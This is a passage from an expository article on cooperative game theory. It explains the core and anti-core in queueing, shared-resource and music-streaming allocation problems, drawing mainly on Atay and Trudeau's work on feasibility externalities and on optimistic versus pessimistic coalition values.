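| Core | (5, 4, 2) | empty | (6, 5, 3) |

When a machine costs 3, the three pairs could serve themselves at costs of 10, 8 and 7. Adding these up counts each agent twice, so if no pair pays more than its own cost, the three agents pay at most 12.5 in total. The cheapest plan for all three costs 13. At this price, a machine works best for two agents, because a third either makes the queue longer or needs a second machine that stands idle half the time.

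At a price of 2, agents 1 and 2 each buy a machine, and agent 3 uses one of them for free in the second period. At a price of 4, all three share one machine, and the money they save makes up for the waiting. The core is empty at every price between 2 and 4.

Atay and Trudeau prove that, for any number of agents, the core is non-empty if a machine costs no more than the waiting cost of the agent in the middle of the ranking. The same is true if a machine costs at least as much as the extra waiting caused by sharing one machine, which is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 in the example. Between these two prices, the core can switch between empty and non-empty. With four agents whose waiting costs are 20, 15, 10 and 5, it is non-empty only at prices up to 15, from 20 to 25, and from 50 upwards.

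When a machine costs 3, the anti-core of the last game is empty too. Agents 1 and 2 would each still buy their own machine after the others had chosen, and would pay 6 and 5. Agent 3 would use the third period on the others' machine and pay 3. An allocation in the anti-core would charge each agent at least these amounts, which add up to 14, more than the total cost of 13. By a general theorem, the anti-core of the last game is empty whenever the core of the first game is empty.

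Atay and Trudeau also consider people already in a queue who can pay to open another line, such as spectators waiting at a stadium's ticket control. The agreements these people can reach depend on who may use the new line. Suppose five people, in queue order, have waiting costs of 20, 15, 13, 13 and 5, and can open a second line for 18. The first person gains nothing, but the other four can together save 46 after paying for the line.

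If only those who pay may use the new line, and they may rearrange themselves as long as nobody else waits longer, the four groups of three can save 36, 25, 44 and 38. Each person belongs to three of these groups, so the four people would need to save at least 143/3, or about 47.7, in total to satisfy every group. They cannot save that much, so the core is empty. If the new line is open to everyone, a group that pays for it also shortens the wait for people who did not pay, so it gains less from acting alone. Atay and Trudeau prove that the core is then never empty, provided the people with the highest waiting costs are already at the front.

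## What going first and going last guarantee

In the queue and river problems, some division always met the bounds from both the game of going first and the game of going last. In the runway and claims problems, the two games gave the same bounds. In some shared production problems, no division could meet the optimistic bounds. Atay and Trudeau explain these differences with a general model, published in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2026.

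### Actions and what outsiders leave possible

Each agent chooses an action. A creditor takes money from the estate, a country consumes water, a person in a queue takes a period, and a user of a network builds a link. An agent can also do nothing. Agent i's action aᵢ brings revenue Rᵢ(aᵢ), which is negative if the action costs money.

An agent's revenue depends only on its own action. Outsiders affect a coalition by changing which actions it can choose. Let f(S, a) be the set of joint actions available to coalition S when the outsiders have chosen a, and f(S, 0) the set when they have done nothing. The feasibility externality is negative if f(S, a) is always a subset of f(S, 0), and positive if f(S, a) always contains f(S, 0).

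A coalition's first-game value, v_F(S), is the most its members can jointly get from f(S, 0). Its last-game value, v_L(S), is the most they can get from f(S, a) when a is the outsiders' own best choice.

Suppose Ann and Ben rent a flat with a large and a small room. Ann values the large room at 10 more than its rent and the small room at 6 more. Ben values the large room at 9 more than its rent and the small room at 1 more. The total is highest, at 15, when Ben gets the large room and Ann gets the small one.

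| | Chooses first | Chooses last |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 9 | 1 |
| Both | 15 | 15 |

The model needs one condition, which Atay and Trudeau call feasibility complementarity. If one group chooses first and the rest choose from what remains, all the agents together must be able to choose the resulting combination. Conversely, if all the agents together can choose a combination, each group must be able to choose its part after the others have chosen theirs.

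The flat meets this condition, but budgets may not if one person's spending affects another's budget. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a budget of 100 euros, and every euro Ben spends reduces Ann's budget by one euro, while Ann's spending does not affect Ben's. If Ann goes first, she can spend 100 euros, and Ben can then spend 100 too. But they cannot plan this together, because Ann has no budget left if Ben spends 100.

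### Why the upper bounds also secure the lower bounds

Atay and Trudeau's first main result is that any division that gives no coalition more than its optimistic value also gives every coalition at least its pessimistic value. In other words, the anti-core of the optimistic game lies inside the core of the pessimistic game. The proof for negative externalities has four steps.

1. Let S choose first and the outsiders O choose last. By the condition above, their actions form a plan that all the agents could have chosen together.
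2. Nobody's revenue depends on what the others do, so this plan brings v_F(S) + v_L(O) in total. No plan brings more than v(N), the best total for everyone, so v_F(S) + v_L(O) ≤ v(N).
3. With negative externalities, going first is optimistic. If a division gives S at most v_F(S), the outsiders receive at least v(N) − v_F(S). By step 2, this is at least v_L(O).
4. Every coalition is the set of outsiders for some other coalition, so every coalition receives at least its last-game value.

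With positive externalities, "first" and "last" swap places in steps 3 and 4. The argument does not depend on which of several equally good options the first group picks.

Ann may receive at most 10, so Ben receives at least 5, more than the 1 he could get by choosing last. Ben may receive at most 9, so Ann receives at least 6. The upper bounds therefore allow Ann anything from 6 to 10, while the lower bounds allow her anything from 6 to 14. An allocation can meet the lower bounds without meeting the upper bounds. For example, if Ann receives 14 and Ben 1, both lower bounds hold, but Ann gets more than she would with first choice of the rooms.

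The budget example shows why the condition matters. If each euro spent is worth one euro, Ann and Ben can gain 100 together. Each could gain 100 by going first, so giving all 100 to Ann respects both upper bounds. But Ben can gain 100 even if he goes last, so this division violates his lower bound.

The inclusion makes it easier to show that a rule is stable. If the optimistic game is concave, its Shapley value meets the upper bounds, and therefore the lower bounds too. Maniquet had shown that the queueing game in which a coalition goes first is concave, so the minimal transfer rule also meets the bounds from going last, without a separate check. By the same argument, the folk rule is in the core of Bird's game.

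### When nobody needs to pay anyone

Atay and Trudeau's second main result is that, when the externality is negative, at least one division always meets the upper bounds. Without such a division, the inclusion would be of little use.

Under the plan that is best for all the agents together, each coalition can carry out its part while the outsiders carry out theirs. With negative externalities, it could also do so if the outsiders did nothing. A coalition that goes first could therefore choose its part of the plan, so v_F(S) is at least the revenue from that part. So if the agents follow the plan and make no payments, no coalition receives more than its upper bound, v_F(S), or, by the first result, less than its lower bound.

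In the flat, Ann takes the small room and gains 6, and Ben takes the large room and gains 9. In the queue with waiting costs of 3, 2 and 1, the three people bear their own total waiting costs of 3, 4 and 3. In the claims problem, any way of paying out the whole estate is a best plan, so every solution is a division without payments. This is another reason they are all in the core.

The result guarantees stability under a particular assumption about rights, but it doesn't guarantee fairness. Ben pays nothing for the better room, although Ann would take it if she had first choice. As with the river, someone with a recognised right to the resource could reasonably reject a division without payments.

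With positive externalities, the argument fails. Suppose a street lamp costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two neighbours. Together they gain 6 by buying it. Neither would buy it alone, so each gains 0 whether they go first or wait for the other. The upper bounds therefore add up to 0, but the neighbours have 6 to divide. Under the best plan, each might pay 5, but 5 buys nothing unless the other also contributes. The lower bounds are also 0, so the neighbours can still share the 6 in any way that leaves neither worse off.

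Runways and networks avoid this problem because the outsiders build what they need in any case, and a coalition can then still carry out its part of the best plan. In a network, for instance, each member can build the first link on his path in the cheapest tree, because it leads to the source or to someone who is already connected or soon will be. A coalition that goes last therefore pays at most the cost of these links. So when each user pays for his own link, no coalition pays less than its optimistic cost. Atay and Trudeau note that this division, without payments between users, is Bird's rule.

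The paper concludes that stable agreements are harder to guarantee when agents help each other than when they get in each other's way. Agents who compete for rooms or water have much to gain by coordinating, and an agent who leaves faces outsiders who have already taken the best options. Agents who benefit from each other's spending are tempted to let others spend first.

### When the order makes no difference

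The third result gives the condition for the two games to be dual, meaning that a coalition's optimistic value is always v(N) minus the outsiders' pessimistic value. By step 2 of the first proof, v_F(S) + v_L(O) is the total that S and O reach when S chooses first and O chooses last. This sum equals v(N) exactly when it is the best possible total. The games are therefore dual if and only if, for every coalition S, the two groups reach the best total when they choose in this order and each considers only its own value. If S has several equally good choices, the one used to define v_L must lead to the best total.

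When Ben chooses first, he takes the large room and Ann takes the small one, for a total of 15. When Ann chooses first, the total is only 10 + 1 = 11. This one case is enough to rule out duality.

The loss also equals the gap between the two sets of bounds. Ann and Ben lose 4 if Ann chooses first. The upper bound on Ann's payoff guarantees Ben 5, and his own lower bound guarantees him 1, which is 4 less. In general, when the externality is negative, the upper bound on the outsiders' payoff guarantees a coalition more than its last-game value does, and the difference is the amount lost when the outsiders choose first.

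You can therefore recognise dual games without calculating the value of any coalition, by checking whether people who choose in turn can waste anything. They can't waste anything if everyone needs a fixed amount, or if the total is a sum of money that someone pays out in full.

### The cases compared

The table applies the three results to all the problems.

| Problem | Externality | Optimistic order | Dual | Some division meets all optimistic bounds | Reason |
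|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | positive | last | yes | always | The final runway is the same in any order |
| Estate | negative | first | yes | always | The bank always pays out everything |
| Network | positive | last | no | always | Early builders may choose a bad route, but they always connect |
| River, countries always want more | negative | first | no | always | The first group keeps water that is worth more elsewhere |
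| River, countries can have enough | negative | first | no | always | The first group may leave some water, but not always the best amount |
| Queue for one machine | negative | first | no | always | People with low waiting costs may take early places |
| Queue with machines for sale | positive | last | no | sometimes | Early buyers ignore what idle periods are worth to others |
| Production, each unit costs more | negative | first | no | always | Early buyers ignore that they raise the cost for others |
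| Production, each unit costs less | positive | last, but not always | no | sometimes | Early buyers may buy too little or nothing |
| Production with fixed needs | either | first if unit costs rise, last if they fall | yes | always | The total quantity never changes |
| Streaming subscriptions | negative | first | yes | always | Artists always receive the whole amount |
| Polluted river with abatement | direct harm | first | no | always | The results hold if the last to arrive bear the harm |

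The "always" follows from the second result for every problem with a negative externality. The runway, the network and production with fixed needs have, or can have, positive externalities, so the answer depends on the particular problem. The polluted river is outside the model, but step 2 of the first proof still works if the harm is counted exactly once when one group's costs are added to the other's.

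### Sharing subscriptions among musicians

Music streaming platforms pay an estimated 65–70% of their revenue to artists and record labels. Most of the revenue comes from monthly subscriptions, which give listeners access to every artist for a single price. *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2024; published in *Information Economics and Policy* in 2025) treats the division of this money as a cooperative game among the artists.

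In the pessimistic game, a coalition of artists collects only the subscriptions of listeners who played only its members. In the optimistic game, it collects the subscriptions of everyone who played at least one of its members. Suppose three listeners each pay 10, and the platform pays the full 30 to artists A, B and C. The listeners played the artists as follows.

| | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 |
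|---|---|---|---|
| Artist A | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Artist B | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Artist C | 0 | 30 | 60 |

The pessimistic value of B and C together is 20, since listeners 2 and 3 played no other artists. The optimistic value of A is 10, from listener 1. These add up to 30, as do the pessimistic value of any other coalition and the optimistic value of its outsiders. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero proved this duality directly. Atay and Trudeau point out that it also follows from their general result, because the artists divide all the subscriptions regardless of who collects first.

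The two games therefore have the same Shapley value. In the optimistic game, a coalition collects a listener's subscription if it contains at least one artist the listener played, just as a coalition of airlines pays for a runway segment if at least one member needs it. So the Shapley value splits each subscription equally among the artists the listener played. Platforms originally paid artists in proportion to their total plays (pro rata) but have gradually been moving to a user-centric method, which divides each listener's subscription in proportion to that listener's plays.

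| Method | Artist A | Artist B | Artist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| User-centric | 9 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The pro rata division is outside the core. Listeners 2 and 3 together paid 20 and played only B and C, but these artists together receive 12. Artist A receives 18, although A's only listener paid 10. The other two divisions are in the core.

Choosing between them depends on whether the number of plays should matter. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero proved that only the equal split meets four conditions:

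- If the listeners fall into two separate groups, the results for the two groups add up to the result for all of them.
- The artists played by any group of listeners together receive at least what those listeners paid.
- Every listener has the same total influence.
- Artists with exactly the same listeners receive the same amount.

The user-centric method meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Someone who wants to reward artists for being played often will therefore reject the fourth. Under the equal split, B receives as much as A from listener 1 for a ninth of the plays, and would have received the same amount for a single play. But some in the music industry worry that paying by the number of plays encourages artists to produce more and shorter songs, and the equal split removes that incentive.

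### Outsiders who want to do harm

In the alpha game, a coalition acts first and the outsiders then try to minimise its payoff. The beta game reverses this order, so the coalition responds to the hostile outsiders. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) traces both games to Aumann's work of 1959. Atay and Trudeau use the two names the other way round.

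| Who acts first | Aumann's name | Atay and Trudeau's name | Value with negative externalities | Value with positive externalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition | alpha | beta | first-game value | first-game value |
| Hostile outsiders | beta | alpha | last-game value or less | first-game value |

Hostile outsiders cannot harm a coalition that acts first, because its revenue then depends only on its own actions. If the outsiders act first and the externality is positive, the worst they can do is take no action, which leaves the coalition in the same position as if it had acted first. Their hostility therefore matters only when they act first and the externality is negative.

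In Aumann's setting, acting second can only help a coalition, because it can still choose any of its actions and knows what the others have done. With negative feasibility externalities, however, outsiders who move first can remove some of the coalition's options.

Ben could keep Ann out by renting both rooms and leaving the small one empty, just as the friends could buy a spare cinema ticket to keep the third one out. Ann could do the same to him. If both expect this, neither has a positive lower bound on their share, and a division that gives all 15 to Ben is in the core.

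Atay and Trudeau rule out such threats in their 2024 preprint with two principles. A coalition chooses what is best for it, given what is still possible, so nobody can lower its value by assuming that it harms itself. Outsiders who act before the coalition also choose what is best for themselves, which excludes unrealistic generosity as well as unrealistic threats. This resembles subgame perfection in non-cooperative game theory, which requires a strategy to be in a player's interest at every point where the player may have to act on it.

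Threats that cost nothing remain possible, since the outsiders may still pick whichever of their equally good choices is worst for the coalition.

The ban is convincing if outsiders choose once and cannot commit in advance. It is less convincing if Ben has a reputation for carrying out threats or has signed a contract that obliges him to. Cooperative game theory already assumes that agents can make binding agreements with each other, so the ban adds the assumption that they cannot bind themselves to harm others.

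### Coalitions whose members act at different times

The published paper assumes that a coalition acts either entirely before the outsiders or entirely after them. In the preprint, Atay and Trudeau ask whether these are the best and worst cases. They let some members of a coalition act first, then the outsiders as a group, then the remaining members. The optimistic value is the highest the coalition can reach with any such split, and the pessimistic value is the lowest.

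With negative externalities, suppose a coalition splits, so that some members go before the outsiders and others after. It does no better than if all its members went first, because those who wait never have more options than they would have had before the outsiders. It does no worse than if they all went last, because the early members can make the choices they would have made at the end. The outsiders then still have their best option and gain no new ones, so they choose as they would have anyway.

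With positive externalities, going first together is the worst case for a coalition, because the outsiders can only add to the options of members who wait. A split between early and late members can be better than going last together, as it was in shared production with falling unit costs, but only if the coalition cares about exactly what the outsiders do and its early members can change their actions. The first condition fails in a network with one source, and the second fails in production with fixed needs.

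When a coalition does better by having some members act early and others late than by having all of them go last, the true upper bounds are higher than those of the last game. Atay and Trudeau state the inclusion result only for the last-game bounds, but their proof also works for the higher ones. The actions of the early members, the outsiders and the late members form a plan that everyone could have chosen together. The outsiders gain at least as much as they would by going first, since the early members have only added to their options. The coalition's optimistic value and the outsiders' first-game value therefore add up to at most v(N), as in step 2.

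The published version defines the optimistic and pessimistic games by having the coalition go first or last, and refers readers to the preprint for other orders. This makes the values much easier to calculate. With other orders, a coalition of ten agents has 1,024 possible splits, and each requires its own prediction of how the outsiders will react.

The preprint also suggests a value between the two extremes, where a coalition goes last but can pay the outsiders to undo what they have done. If Ann has taken the large room, she will give it up for at least 10. Ben gains 1 if she keeps it, and the two can reach 15 together if she gives it up, so he would pay up to 14. This leaves him with between 1 and 5, depending on the price. His own lower bound guarantees him 1 and the upper bound on Ann guarantees him 5, and any price in between gives him a weighted average of the two.

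### Outsiders who act separately, and direct effects

Both versions assume that the outsiders act as one group. This affects only the game in which the coalition goes last, since a coalition that goes first acts before the outsiders do. Even there, it makes no difference in many cases. Whether or not they cooperate, airlines build the longest runway any of them needs, creditors take everything they can claim, users of a network all connect, and countries that always want more water consume all they can reach. But the assumption matters in production with falling unit costs. An agent who waited for the other two could gain 7 if those two bought as a group, but nothing if they chose separately, because they would then buy nothing.

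In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) let each coalition assign probabilities to the ways outsiders might group themselves. The assumptions that the outsiders all separate or all stay together are special cases in which one grouping has probability 1. In the market with three firms, a firm that leaves the cartel earns 9 if the other two compete and 16 if they merge. An equal share of the cartel's profit is 12, so the firm stays as long as it thinks the probability of a merger is at most 3/7.

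Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that an equal split is also in the core for larger games with identical agents, if coalitions consider large groups of outsiders sufficiently unlikely as the number of agents grows. They justify this assumption by the difficulty of coordinating many people. But coalitions may be wrong about what outsiders would do, and an agreement that depends on such a mistake may not survive once the members learn more.

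The model also leaves out direct effects on revenue, such as pollution. With direct effects, what a coalition gains by going first depends on how the outsiders respond. In an example from Chakrabarti and colleagues, two agents each choose a level of activity between 0 and 1. An agent that chooses x when the other chooses y gains x(1 − x − 2y). Whoever goes first chooses 1/2, the other does best by choosing 0, and the first gains 1/4. This is also the most they can gain together. If each agent insists on at least what it could gain by going first, their demands total 1/2, so the core is empty. If 1/4 is instead the most each agent may receive, they can split the 1/4 in any way that leaves neither with less than 0.

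With direct effects, going last may also no longer be the worst case, even if the externality is negative. In the preprint, Atay and Trudeau give an example in which four agents each need a job done on a machine. An employee can adjust the machine only every two periods, so two jobs share each setting, and some pairs of jobs harm each other. The pessimistic value counts both the harm a coalition causes and the harm it suffers. If agents 1 and 2 both go last, agents 3 and 4 take the first and third periods, so agents 1 and 2 can choose the less harmful way to pair the jobs, and their cost is 14. If agent 1 goes first, agents 3 and 4 choose their periods so that agent 2 has to share a setting with agent 4, the most harmful combination, and the cost to agents 1 and 2 rises to 18.

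The original ranking can still hold in some cases. The preprint reports that in the pipeline problem of Trudeau and Rosenthal, where a coalition compensates outsiders for the pollution it causes, going first is the best case and going last is the worst.
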